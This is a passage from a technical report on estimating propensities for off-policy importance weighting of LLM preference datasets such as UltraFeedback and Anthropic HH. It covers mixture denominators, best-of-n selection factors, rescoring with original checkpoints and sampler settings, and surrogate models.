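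They tested it on four classification datasets of handwritten digits, letters and satellite images, treating each label as an action and simulating logs from two to five policies. When the estimators used the true logging probabilities, the new estimator had less error than the component, mixture and weighted ones in all 276 comparisons. On one digit dataset with two equally sized logs, the standard deviation was 0.026 with component weights, 0.0091 with mixture weights, 0.0075 with the weighted estimator, and 0.0047 with the new estimator.

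Huh and Seo's estimator won 262 of the 276 comparisons when the logging probabilities were estimated. They also made a version that predicts feedback and compared it with the estimator from Kallus and colleagues. This version won all 92 comparisons with known probabilities and 66 of 92 with estimated ones. Their theory explains why estimating the probabilities reduces accuracy. Without a feedback prediction, an error in the probabilities generally affects the result directly, instead of being multiplied by another small error. With estimated probabilities, the weighted estimator sometimes did worse than the plain mixture, because its weights depend on how noisy each source is, which has to be estimated from noisy probabilities.

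These win rates probably don't carry over to text. The classification tasks have between 6 and 26 possible outputs, and Huh and Seo raised any estimated propensity below 0.001 to that value. Nearly every response in a preference dataset would have a propensity below 0.001. The correction would also do little for long responses. If only one model could plausibly have written each response, the correction is nearly constant within each model's share of the data, and these constants cancel in the overall average. The plain mixture denominator is the part of this work that transfers most easily.

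### The cost of scoring every response under every model

Computing component weights for the full UltraFeedback dataset requires scoring each of its 255,864 responses once. Mixture weights require scoring each response under all 17 models, or about 4.35 million scorings, assuming that all the models are available.

Elvira and colleagues describe other valid denominators that take less computation. One averages over only the sources used in a given round of sampling. For UltraFeedback, those would be the four models that answered the same prompt, which cuts the work to about a million scorings. The analyst needs all four responses, and the four models together must cover the target. For a similar scheme with two sources, Elvira and colleagues prove that the variance is no higher than with component weights and no lower than with the best use of the full mixture. They expect the same with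 more sources.

Another option is to sort the models into groups in advance and average the response's probability over the group that contains the model that wrote it. Merging two groups lowers the variance, so an analyst can make the groups as large as the budget allows. With this option, each group has to cover the target by itself.

### The probability of a pair

A mixture denominator that is correct for single responses may be wrong for a pair. Ackermann and colleagues multiply two single-response weights, which is correct when both responses are independent draws from one policy. In UltraFeedback, the two responses come from different models, so GPT-4 can't have written both, and the responses aren't independent draws from the mixture.

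If the two models are a random pair of different ones from a pool of K, the probability (or density) of the pair is

μ_pair(y₁,y₂|x) = [ sum over all j ≠ k of μ_j(y₁|x) μ_k(y₂|x) ] / ( K(K − 1) )

Elvira and colleagues give the general version of this result. Each response on its own still follows the mixture, but the joint probability of the two responses is no longer the product of their mixture probabilities.

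Take a pool of two models, A and B. Response y₁ has probability 0.5 under A and 0.1 under B, and y₂ has probability 0.1 under A and 0.5 under B. Each response has a mixture probability of 0.3. The density of the pair depends on how the dataset's builders assigned the models:

| Who writes the two responses | Calculation | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Two different models | (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 2 | 0.13 |
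| A model drawn afresh for each response | 0.3 × 0.3 | 0.09 |
| One model writes both | (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5) / 2 | 0.05 |

If the target policy gives each response probability 0.3, the pair's weight is 0.09/0.13 = 0.69 in the top row, 1 in the middle row and 1.8 in the bottom row. Using the product of mixtures when the models always differ would give this pair 44% too much weight. If both responses were typical of A, it would give the pair too little weight.

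If the labels show that A wrote y₁ and B wrote y₂, the analyst could also use the component version, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This version is also unbiased, but only if every component covers the target, and it is noisier than the mixture version.

The problem shrinks as the pool of models grows. The density for pairs from two different models leaves out the cases in which one model writes both responses, and divides by K(K − 1) instead of K². It can therefore exceed the product of mixtures by a factor of at most K/(K − 1), which is 2 for two models but only 1.06 for 17. With 17 models, the factor is almost exactly 1.06 for two long responses that no other models would plausibly have written, and rescaling the weights removes it. The density can also be far below the product when one model accounts for nearly all the probability of both responses, but such pairs seldom appear in the data. Using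 the product, which is simpler, therefore causes little error for random pairs from the full UltraFeedback dataset.

The same can't be said for HH. In the base stage one model wrote both responses, so the density is the product of that model's two probabilities. Pooling the stages gives something close to the bottom row of the table, except that the two responses sometimes came from different models. A formula that covers all these designs is

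μ_pair(y₁,y₂|x) = sum over all j and k of α_jk(x) μ_j(y₁|x) μ_k(y₂|x)

where α_jk(x) is the share of prompts like x for which component j wrote the first response and component k the second.

### Mixing weights that depend on the prompt

The shares α_jk(x) need to depend on the prompt x because sources often answer different kinds of prompts. In HH, the base model supplied 53% of all comparisons, rejection sampling 33% and the online models 14%. For harmlessness prompts, the shares are 95%, 5% and zero. Suppose a response to a harmlessness prompt has probability 0.1 under the base model and 0.4 under the policies of the two later stages. The harmlessness shares give the correct mixture probability, about 0.11. Using the overall shares would give 0.24 and cut the response's weight by more than half.

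*Infinite-horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation with Multiple Behavior Policies* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) deals with the same problem in control tasks such as driving a simulated taxi, where different policies tend to reach different situations. It weights each policy by its overall share multiplied by how often that policy encounters the situation, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Similarly, a conversation history full of polished answers probably came from one of the later HH models, so the next response probably did too. An analyst who has the stage names can avoid this inference by handling each stage separately. Otherwise, the analyst has to estimate the mixing weights for each kind of prompt.

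For UltraFeedback, apparently only the choice of principle depended on the prompt's source. The mixing weight of a component that pairs one model with one principle is therefore 1/17 times the probability of that principle for that source.

### Pairs selected by score

Selection by score multiplies the density by another factor. The simplest case is best-of-n, which Anthropic used for the rejection-sampling stage of HH. For a response y to be the winner, the model has to write it and the other n − 1 candidates have to score lower. Let F(y) be the chance that a random candidate for the same prompt scores lower than y. When ties are negligible, the probability that y is the winner is approximately

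n · μ_j(y|x) · F(y)ⁿ⁻¹

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an exact expression for the probability of a response after best-of-n selection when all scores are unique, and *BOND* (2024) derives one that allows ties. With 16 candidates, selection makes a response that beats 90% of the model's attempts 3.3 times as probable, and one that beats only half of them about 2,000 times less probable. Some datasets pair the best candidate with the worst, and *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) also covers that case. For the worst candidate, the factor by which selection changes the probability has 1 − F(y) in place of F(y), where F(y) is the share of the model's attempts that y beats.

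For a given winner and loser to appear together in the binarized version of UltraFeedback, their models have to be among the four that answered the prompt, the remaining two responses have to score below the winner, and the random choice of a rejected response has to pick this loser. Multiplying these chances gives

density ≈ 4 · μ_pair(y_w,y_l|x) · (chance that the remaining two responses both score below y_w)

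when the loser scores lower than the winner, and zero otherwise. If a typical response from another model has a 90% chance of scoring below the winner, the factor is 4 × 0.81 = 3.24. If the chance is 30%, it is 4 × 0.09 = 0.36. So the binarized data contain comparisons with a mediocre winner at about a ninth of the rate of comparisons with an excellent one, relative to how often the models produced such pairs.

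Weights that leave out this factor are biased even if every model's probabilities are exact. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) draws the same distinction in its own setting, where importance weighting is unbiased for two independent draws but not for a pair that a rule picked from a pool of candidates. Estimating the factor would take many more scored responses to each prompt. It is easier to go back to the full dataset, pair the four responses at random, and use the scores only to decide which response in each pair is preferred. This removes the selection factor, and the density is again the average over different models.

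## Recomputing probabilities with the original models

The denominators in the previous section all depend on μ_j(y|x), the probability that model j generates response y to input x. If the model's weights are public, an analyst can run the recorded response through the model and read off the probability of each token. This procedure, called rescoring, takes one pass per response and generates no new text. It gives the right propensity only if the analyst has the model, input and sampling rules that produced the response.

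### Rescoring a response

1. Load the checkpoint that wrote the response, down to the exact version.
2. Rebuild the full input: the system prompt, any earlier turns and the prompt itself, arranged in the model's chat template, the fixed layout that marks who is speaking.
3. Split the response into tokens with the same model's tokenizer.
4. Run the model over the input and response together, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position.
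5. Change those probabilities as the sampler did, applying the temperature, any truncation and any penalty for repetition.
6. Add up the logarithms of the recorded tokens' probabilities, including the end marker's if the model produced one.

Standard software can do much of this. vLLM, a popular program for running language models, has an option that returns log-probabilities for supplied text, described in its *Sampling Parameters* documentation. The same page is a useful checklist for step 5 because it lists three kinds of repetition penalty and several truncation rules that a dataset's paper may not mention. The analyst also has to find out whether the software reports probabilities from before or after step 5. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) lists this as one reason why reported probabilities differ from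 those used to sample the tokens.

A closely related checkpoint is a poor substitute for the model that wrote the response. Li and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning on responses from a copy frozen at the starting weights. The gap between the two models' log-probabilities for a whole response grew by about 0.7 nats per training step. A nat is a difference of 1 in the natural logarithm, or a factor of 2.72 in probability, so ten steps changed a typical response's probability about a thousandfold. The gap will grow at different rates in other training runs, but Anthropic's online models for HH changed every week, so one week's model can't be used to recompute probabilities for the next week's responses.

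### Temperature and truncation

A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches p, as *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) defines it, and gives the rest a probability of zero. Here is the effect on a vocabulary of three tokens:

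| Settings | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.907 | 0.074 | 0.019 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 0.778 | 0.222 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5, then top-p 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the lower temperature has already raised token A's probability above 0.9, so only A remains in the allowed set. The order of operations also matters for other combinations. Top-k truncation keeps only the k most likely tokens, and vLLM applies it before top-p, according to *FlashSampling* (2026). With k = 2 and p = 0.75, top-k removes token C, which raises A's share to 0.778, so top-p then removes B. The reverse order keeps B.

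Small changes in each token's probability add up over a response. The 200-token response in the first section, with a probability of 0.7 per token, had a log-probability of −71. At temperature 0.5, each token has a probability of 0.907 and the response has a log-probability of −19. Assuming the wrong temperature would make this propensity wrong by a factor of more than 10²².

The UltraFeedback paper doesn't report the sampling temperature, which is hard to infer from the responses' text alone. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to recognize how a Llama model's responses had been sampled. The classifiers told pairs of sampling methods apart with 50–60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy in distinguishing among five temperatures from 0 to 1 was 37.9%, compared with 20% for guessing.

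Those classifiers worked from one response at a time, without the model's probabilities. An analyst with the weights can do much better by rescoring all of a model's responses at several temperatures and keeping the temperature with the highest total log-probability. Cui and colleagues report that the average UltraFeedback response has 305 tokens, and each model wrote about 15,000 responses, so the analyst has about 4.6 million tokens per model from which to estimate one temperature. Other mistakes in the rescoring will bias this estimate. For instance, leaving out the system prompt makes the recorded words look less likely than they were, so a higher temperature will seem to fit them better.

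### When the answer is zero

A response in the dataset can't have had a propensity of zero, because a model produced it. A recomputed zero therefore means some part of the reconstruction is wrong. It also makes the importance weight infinite. Deleting the response or replacing the zero with a small number would avoid the infinite weight but hide the mistake.

Zero probabilities for responses throughout a dataset suggest that the assumed sampling settings are wrong. Suppose the original sampler used no truncation, but the analyst assumes top-p 0.9, and 3% of the recorded tokens fall outside the set it allows. Only about one in 440 responses of 200 tokens would have a nonzero probability, so even a small sample would rule out the assumption.

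Scattered zeros may come from rounding. In the table above, the probabilities of tokens A and B add up to exactly 0.9, so a tiny error in the sum decides whether token C stays in the set. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives a real example of rounding changing which tokens are allowed. Qwen3-8B, always taking its most likely token, wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers". A second program with the same weights agreed closely on most of these words, but after "states" its most likely token was a colon and a blank line. Under the rule of always taking the top token, the second program gives the recorded sentence a probability of 0, although its true propensity was 1. For ordinary top-p sampling, a reasonable repair is to put a token that narrowly missed the cutoff back into the set and rescale the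 probabilities.

Truncation can also leave the target policy giving probability to tokens that the behavior policy could never sample. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes two ways to avoid this in reinforcement learning. One is to turn truncation off while sampling, and the other is to apply the sampler's list of allowed tokens to the model being trained. According to the reading notes *Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), *DeepSeek-V3.2*'s developers saved the lists during sampling and applied them in training. Only the second method works for a finished dataset, and the analyst has to recompute the lists with the original model. The weighted data then represent the target policy restricted to those tokens, which may not be the policy the analyst cares about.

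### Token boundaries and endings

Preference datasets store text, but models produce tokens, and the same text can come from different tokens. Suppose a model can write "unlikely" as one token with probability 0.10, or as "un" followed by "likely" with probability 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. The word's total probability is 0.11. The tokenizer always splits the word the same way, here as a single token, so rescoring gives 0.10 however the model wrote it. That is close enough to the total in this case, but if the sampler used an unusual split, the probability of that split may be very different from the probability of the tokenizer's. Li and colleagues recommend saving token IDs instead of text, which avoids the problem for new data. For old data, the analyst can at least undo any trimming of spaces or blank lines.

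The analyst has to decide for each response whether to include the end marker's probability, and should leave it out if the response hit a length limit. vLLM leaves special markers out of the text by default, so a file that keeps only text doesn't show whether a response finished or was cut off. If a response was cut off after "The main reason is", the model might give the end marker a probability of one in a million at that point, and including it would make the propensity a million times too small. When a cluster of responses has exactly the same number of tokens, that number is usually the limit.

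Some samplers stop when a chosen phrase appears and then delete the phrase. The model generated it, so its probability belongs in the product.

### Numerical differences between programs

Even with the right weights, input and settings, two programs will rarely give identical probabilities. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the total can depend on the order in which numbers are added, and different programs use different orders. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* notes that changing how many responses a single program processes at once can change the result. Rounding is coarse in BF16, a common 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that two programs agree much more closely in FP16, a 16-bit format with eight times the precision. An analyst can choose the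 format for rescoring, but can't change the rounding that took place when the model wrote the response.

Researchers in reinforcement learning have measured these gaps because they usually generate responses with one program and train with another. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory, can make the gaps far larger. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?*, measured a gap of 0.0008 nats per token between a standard BF16 engine and the training program for a 7-billion-parameter model. With quantization in every layer, the gap was 0.56 to 0.68. Li and colleagues found about 0.02 for an 8-bit sampler on smaller models. The table multiplies these averages by 305 tokens, the length of a typical UltraFeedback response:

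| Original sampler | Gap per token (nats) | Gap per response (nats) | Factor in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 7B model | 0.0008 | 0.24 | 1.3 |
| 8-bit, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.01 | 3 | 21 |
| 8-bit, small Qwen3 models | 0.02 | 6 | 450 |
| 4-bit or 8-bit in every layer, 7B model | 0.56–0.68 | 171–207 | 10⁷⁴–10⁹⁰ |

The Llama figure is also from Yu and colleagues, and it shows that the number of bits is a poor predictor of the error. In the 7B model, most of the error came from the first layer's stored "keys" and "values", intermediate results that a model saves for use with later tokens. Keeping only that layer's keys and values in 16 bits cut the gap for one 8-bit setup from 0.52 to 0.0037.

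These errors accumulate in one direction. Because the responses came from the original sampler, any altered version of it will, on average, give them a lower log-probability. Rescoring with the wrong numerics tends to make propensities too small and weights too large, and the error grows with length. At 0.02 nats per token, a 500-token response would typically gain a factor of about 3,000 in weight over a 100-token response from rounding alone.

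Some tokens can also have large gaps even when the average gap is small. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* reports gaps of nearly 1 nat on the worst tokens for a Qwen3 model with a small average gap. The problem is more serious in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that a small rounding difference can send a token to a different subnetwork and change its probability sharply. Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, had gaps concentrated near zero. UltraFeedback's open models are all dense, but newer datasets may include mixture-of-experts models.

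Small gaps can do serious harm in reinforcement learning. In one experiment in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch*, training reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over 650 steps in a run that used recomputed probabilities, but stayed near 0.93 in a run with exactly matching programs. The errors in the first run fed back into the model at every update. Rescoring a fixed dataset once doesn't create that loop, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm such gaps would do there.

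A short test can measure how much error the analyst's own software adds. Yu, Wang and colleagues had each candidate engine write two responses to each of 16 problems, then rescored the same tokens with a standard engine. Testing six engines took 24 minutes on one GPU. For an old dataset, the analyst can run this test with the program and precision that the original team most likely used. A gap near 0.001 nats per token between the two engines' log-probabilities is negligible compared with other uncertainties, but a gap of 0.5 makes whole-response weights useless.

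### Responses chosen by best-of-n

For a response chosen by best-of-n, the analyst has to multiply the rescored probability by the selection factor from the previous section, n · F(y)ⁿ⁻¹. Here F(y) is the chance that a fresh draw from the same model for the same prompt scores no higher than y. The factor includes n because any of the n candidates could have been y, and F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that none of the others scores higher, if ties are negligible. With n = 16, the factor is about 0.0005 for a median response, 1 for a response that scores higher than 83% of draws, and nearly 16 for one that scores higher than almost all of them.

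Tied scores require the exact formula. Let F⁻(y) be the chance that a draw scores strictly lower than y. Then F(y)ⁿ is the chance that no candidate scores higher than y, and F⁻(y)ⁿ is the chance that every candidate scores lower. So F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ is the chance that the best score equals y's. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives this as the probability of y itself, which holds when no other response has the same score. If a judge gives whole-number scores, many responses will have the same score, and the analyst has to divide the probability among them according to the original tie-breaking rule.

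*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the average change in log-probability from selecting the highest-scoring of n responses as log n − (n − 1)/n, when scores are continuous. For n = 16, that is 1.8 nats, or a factor of about 6 in probability. Unlike rounding error, this change doesn't grow with the length of the response.

To estimate F(y), the analyst draws fresh responses from the original model and scores them with the original scorer. With a hundred draws, the estimated percentile of a response at the 90th percentile would be accurate to within about 3 percentage points, so its selection factor would be uncertain by a factor of about 1.6 in each direction. The scorer has to be the original one because a substitute may rank the response differently. If the original placed a response above 95% of attempts and a substitute places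 it above only 80%, the selection factor drops from 7.4 to 0.56.

If the scorer is lost but the model is still available, the analyst can set an upper limit on the probability of a chosen response. The response must have been among the n candidates, and for a long response the probability of that is about n·μ_j(y|x). *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* finds that an estimate based on this limit is too high by about (n − 1)/n nats on average. For n = 16 that is a modest factor of 2.6. However, the error is largest when the chosen response is mediocre, so it depends on the quality that a reward model is supposed to learn.

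The full calculation is feasible for Cui and colleagues' own best-of-16 experiment, since the model, the reward model and the sampling settings are all public. Choosing the best of 16 responses raised the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 77% to 92%. Anthropic's HH data can't be rescored because Anthropic has released neither the 52-billion-parameter models nor the preference model that chose among their responses.

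### Closed models and human writers

UltraFeedback's three commercial models are closed, so an analyst could rescore their responses only through an interface that accepts an existing response and returns the probability of each token in it. Commercial interfaces to chat models have generally returned log-probabilities, if at all, only for tokens the model generates.

If an interface can continue a partial response and list the most likely next tokens with their probabilities, the analyst can submit the response one token at a time and look up each recorded token in the list. This is slow, taking about 305 requests for an average response and 4.6 million for one model's share of UltraFeedback, and it fails whenever a recorded token isn't on the list. Sampling the model repeatedly and counting matches is impractical for a response with a probability of 10⁻³¹.

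Researchers can't recompute the original probabilities with a later version of a closed model, because it is a different checkpoint even if it has the same name. Once the company retires the original, outsiders can no longer recover its probabilities.

The missing models affect the mixture denominator for every response, including those that open models wrote. For a long response by an open model, leaving them out usually makes little difference, because the model that wrote it supplies nearly all of the mixture probability. Short answers such as "Paris." are an exception, since GPT-4 may well have been as likely to write them as any open model. For a long response by GPT-4, the 14 open models give only a lower limit on the mixture probability, and that limit could be too low by many orders of magnitude.

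A cleaner solution is to drop the closed models' responses from the full dataset and treat the 14 open models as the whole behavior policy. If the original team assigned models at random, each open model then has a mixing weight of 1/14, and about 67% of random pairs remain. Every term in the denominator is computable, provided the open checkpoints are still available. However, this removes GPT-4's high-scoring responses, so if the target policy's responses resemble GPT-4's, the remaining data may contain few similar ones.

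Human-written responses have no checkpoint to restore, so the only way to estimate their probabilities is to train a model to imitate the people who wrote them. The estimates will depend on how well the model imitates the writers.

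## Fitting a surrogate model to the responses

When rescoring is impossible, the usual fallback is to fine-tune a language model on the dataset's responses and use its probabilities as the propensities. This surrogate model needs only the prompts and responses, not source labels, original weights or sampling settings.

Xu and colleagues use a surrogate in their training method, doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO), when the source of the responses is unknown and no well-trained model of it is available. For Anthropic HH, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on both the preferred and the rejected responses for three passes through the data.

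The analyst trains the surrogate with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which raises the log-probability of each recorded token given the prompt and the tokens before it. The analyst then scores the responses at temperature 1 with no truncation, because the original sampling settings have already shaped the recorded text and applying them again would count them twice.

### One model can represent a mixture

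Seventeen models wrote the UltraFeedback responses, but a single surrogate can represent them all, because any distribution over text breaks down into next-token probabilities. Write y_<t for the tokens before position t. For a mixture, the probability of the next token is

μ(y_t|x, y_<t) = sum over j of p(j|x, y_<t) · μ_j(y_t|x, y_<t)

where p(j|x, y_<t) = α_j μ_j(y_<t|x) / [ sum over k of α_k μ_k(y_<t|x) ]

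The factor p(j|x, y_<t) is the probability that component j generated the response, given the prompt and the tokens so far. Before the first token, it equals the mixing weight α_j. Probability then shifts toward the components that were most likely to generate those tokens.

Suppose models A and B each wrote half the data. A starts with "Sure" with probability 0.6 and follows it with an exclamation mark with probability 0.9. For B, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2. The mixture gives "Sure" a probability of 0.35. Once "Sure" has appeared, the probability that A wrote the response is 0.30/0.35 = 0.857, so the exclamation mark has probability 0.857 × 0.9 + 0.143 × 0.2 = 0.80. The product, 0.35 × 0.80 = 0.28, matches the average of the two models' probabilities for "Sure!", which are 0.54 and 0.02. Weighting the two models equally for the exclamation mark as well would give 0.35 × 0.55 = 0.19.

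A language model conditions each token on all the earlier ones, so it can represent this shift. Training raises the average log-probability of responses drawn from μ, and no distribution gives them a higher average than μ itself. With unlimited data and enough capacity, the surrogate would therefore recover the mixture exactly, including mixing weights that vary with the prompt. In HH, for example, it would reproduce the base model's large share of the harmlessness responses even if the data had no stage names.

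An analyst who has source labels can still use them by putting the model's name in each training prompt, so that the surrogate estimates each component separately, and then combining the estimates using the known mixing weights. This requires scoring each UltraFeedback response 17 times instead of once.

A surrogate for single responses doesn't give the joint probability of two responses whose models were not chosen independently. One possible extension is to train the surrogate on both responses in a single sequence, in random order, so that the probability of the second depends on the first.

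### Training only on the chosen responses

For HH, Rafailov and colleagues trained their fallback reference policy only on the preferred responses. Using such a model to estimate the propensity introduces an error that more data won't remove.

Suppose the two responses in a pair are independent draws from μ. Let W(y) be the average win rate of y, meaning the chance that a judge prefers y to a fresh draw from μ. A response can be the chosen one by coming first and winning or by coming second and winning, and each of these has probability μ(y|x)W(y). Therefore

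density among chosen responses = 2 μ(y|x) W(y)

density among rejected responses = 2 μ(y|x) (1 − W(y))

The average of the two densities is μ(y|x), so a surrogate trained on both kinds of response has the right target. A surrogate trained only on chosen responses, even a perfect one, multiplies the propensity by 1.8 for a response with a win rate of 0.9 and by 0.2 for one with a win rate of 0.1. Since the importance weight divides by the propensity, good responses get too little weight and poor ones too much:

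| Win rates of the two responses | Pair's propensity multiplied by | Pair's weight multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 3.24 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.04 | 25 |

Compared with a pair of good responses, a pair of poor ones gets 81 times as much weight as it should.

The distortion is larger in binarized UltraFeedback, where the chosen response is the best of four. If the four responses were independent draws, the best-of-n formula would give chosen responses a density of 4μ(y|x)F(y)³, where F(y) is again the chance that another response scores lower. This is 2.9 times the original propensity when F(y) is 0.9 and 0.004 times when it is 0.1. Training on both columns of the binarized data changes these factors to 1.6 and 0.67. Some distortion remains because the selection rule kept every top response but only a third of the others.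 To estimate the propensities of the original pool, it is better to train on all four responses from the full dataset.

Factors of 1.8 and 0.2 are errors of 0.6 and −1.6 nats, and a surrogate's other errors on a long response may well be bigger. But these two errors depend on the judgments the reward model is supposed to learn, so they don't average out over many pairs.

### What limited data and capacity cost

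Measuring a surrogate's accuracy requires text whose true probabilities are known. To produce such text, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated it as the source, since its probability for any sentence can be computed exactly. They sampled a million sentences from it, trained new models on the sample, and compared the new models' probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 fresh sentences.

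The new models consistently gave the fresh sentences too little probability, with larger errors for rarer sentences. A medium-sized GPT-2 was only slightly better than a small one. More training data reduced the error but didn't eliminate it, and pretrained models fine-tuned on the sample also underestimated the probabilities. Some of the missing probability went to ill-formed text, such as sentences that LeBrun and colleagues had scrambled.

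Fitting a surrogate to UltraFeedback is harder than in the GPT-2 experiment. That experiment had one source, with the same architecture as most of the models trained to imitate it, and no sentence was longer than 128 tokens. UltraFeedback has 17 sources and about a quarter as many texts, with an average length of 305 tokens. LeBrun and colleagues also found larger errors when the source was more predictable, and chat models sampled at a low temperature are very predictable. But today's pretrained models are far better than GPT-2, so their errors may be smaller. No one has yet repeated the experiment on preference data.

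Rescaling the importance weights can't fix an error that grows with rarity, so unusual responses end up with too much weight.

### Why low perplexity does not ensure accurate ratios

People usually judge a language model by its perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token on held-out text. A lower perplexity means the model gives the text a higher probability. Perplexity is a poor guide to importance weights, partly because the errors of all the tokens in a response multiply together.

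Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018), in *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation*, derive the bias that results from using an estimated behavior policy μ̂ in place of μ. In this report's notation, for a quantity f such as a loss,

bias = | average under π of ( 1 − μ(y|x)/μ̂(y|x) ) · f(x,y) |

If the surrogate gives each token of a 305-token response a probability that is 1% too low, the ratio μ/μ̂ is 1.01³⁰⁵, so the weight is about 21 times too large. Yet the surrogate's perplexity would be only 1% above the best possible, say 2.02 instead of 2.00.

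The analyst also doesn't know the best possible perplexity. The average loss is the sum of the randomness in μ and the surrogate's error, and the analyst can measure only the total. A perfect surrogate could have a perplexity of 2.02 if the source were slightly more random.

Perplexity is also an average, so it hides how the error is spread. Take two surrogates whose log-probabilities are 3 nats too low on average, which is about 0.01 nats per token:

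- The first is 3 nats too low on every response. All its weights are 20 times too large, and rescaling removes the error completely.
- The second is exactly right on 90% of responses and 30 nats too low on the rest. One response in ten has a weight that is too large by a factor of 10¹³, and those responses take over the estimate.

Both have the same perplexity on responses of equal length. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) studies this problem through the share of responses that are at least N times as probable under the true source as under the model. It proves that a small error on whole responses limits this share, but that limiting the loss per token is not enough to do so. Conversely, in one of its experiments, few responses had such extreme ratios even though the overall loss was far from ideal.

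The choice of model also matters. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues, 2018) used medical records to estimate how likely doctors were to choose each treatment. The probabilities from neural networks were badly calibrated, meaning they didn't match how often the treatments occurred. A simple nearest-neighbors model, which looks at what doctors did in the most similar cases, was better calibrated and gave more accurate importance-weighted estimates. That method has no direct equivalent for whole responses, which almost never repeat, but the result is a reason not to assume that a more powerful surrogate gives better weights.

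### The case for using the same data

The analyst has to decide whether the surrogate should train on the responses it will later score. In some settings it should. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2019) found in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* that a behavior policy estimated from the same data often gives a more accurate result than the true one.

The two-response example from the first section shows why. The target policy gives A and B probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, their losses are 0.2 and 0.7, and the correct average is 0.50. With the true propensities, the estimate drops to 0.30 if ten logged responses include one B instead of the expected two. If the analyst uses the observed frequencies instead, 0.9 and 0.1, it is

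0.9 × (0.4/0.9) × 0.2 + 0.1 × (0.6/0.1) × 0.7 = 0.50

The sample contained too few B's, and dividing by the observed frequency gave the one B exactly enough extra weight to make up for it. Frequencies from a separate sample can't do this, because their sampling error is different. If B made up three of ten responses in the separate sample, the estimate would be 0.24, which is worse than the estimate from the true propensities.

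Hanna and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulated control tasks. In a small grid world, estimating the policy from the same data gave lower error than using the true policy at every sample size. Estimating it from a separate dataset gave large errors in small samples and matched the true policy's accuracy only as the data grew. Pooling the two datasets was worse than using the original data alone. With neural networks and 400 recorded runs of a simulated robot, same-data estimates gave lower error than the true policy on both robots tested, though the difference was not statistically significant on one of them.

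*Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) explains the result by showing that dividing by observed frequencies is equivalent to using a doubly robust estimator, with each response's average loss in the data as its predicted loss. In the example, the predictions are 0.2 and 0.7, and their average under the target policy is 0.50. If a doubly robust estimator already uses a correct prediction of the feedback, estimating the propensities from the same data brings no further gain in large samples.

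### The case for separate data

Much of the theory on estimated propensities nevertheless assumes that the surrogate is fitted on separate data. Xu and colleagues' analysis of DRPO assumes that the surrogate is independent of the responses it scores. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024) make a similar assumption in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* to prove that their doubly robust objective is unbiased. They also mention in a footnote that estimated probabilities can help even when the true ones are known, so they don't see this benefit as contradicting the assumption.

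Part of the reason is mathematical convenience. If the surrogate is fixed before anyone looks at the data, its error is a fixed function of the response, and a formula like the one from Farajtabar and colleagues describes the bias. Another reason is that a flexible model can overfit, which raises the probabilities of the responses in its training data above their true values. Hanna and colleagues warn that overfitting can make same-data estimates vary widely, and they suggest using a validation set to choose the model and limit how closely it fits.

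### Large models that memorize

The benefit of using the same data depends on conditions that a large surrogate for long responses doesn't meet. The two-response example worked because both possible responses appeared in the sample. UltraFeedback has four responses to each prompt, out of an astronomical number of possible ones. A surrogate that memorized all four would give each a probability of 1/4, and the importance weight would be

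π(y|x) / (1/4) = 4π(y|x)

After rescaling, this is the same as weighting by the target policy's probability and ignoring μ, which the first section showed is correct only if μ was uniform. Memorization therefore removes the correction the surrogate was supposed to provide.

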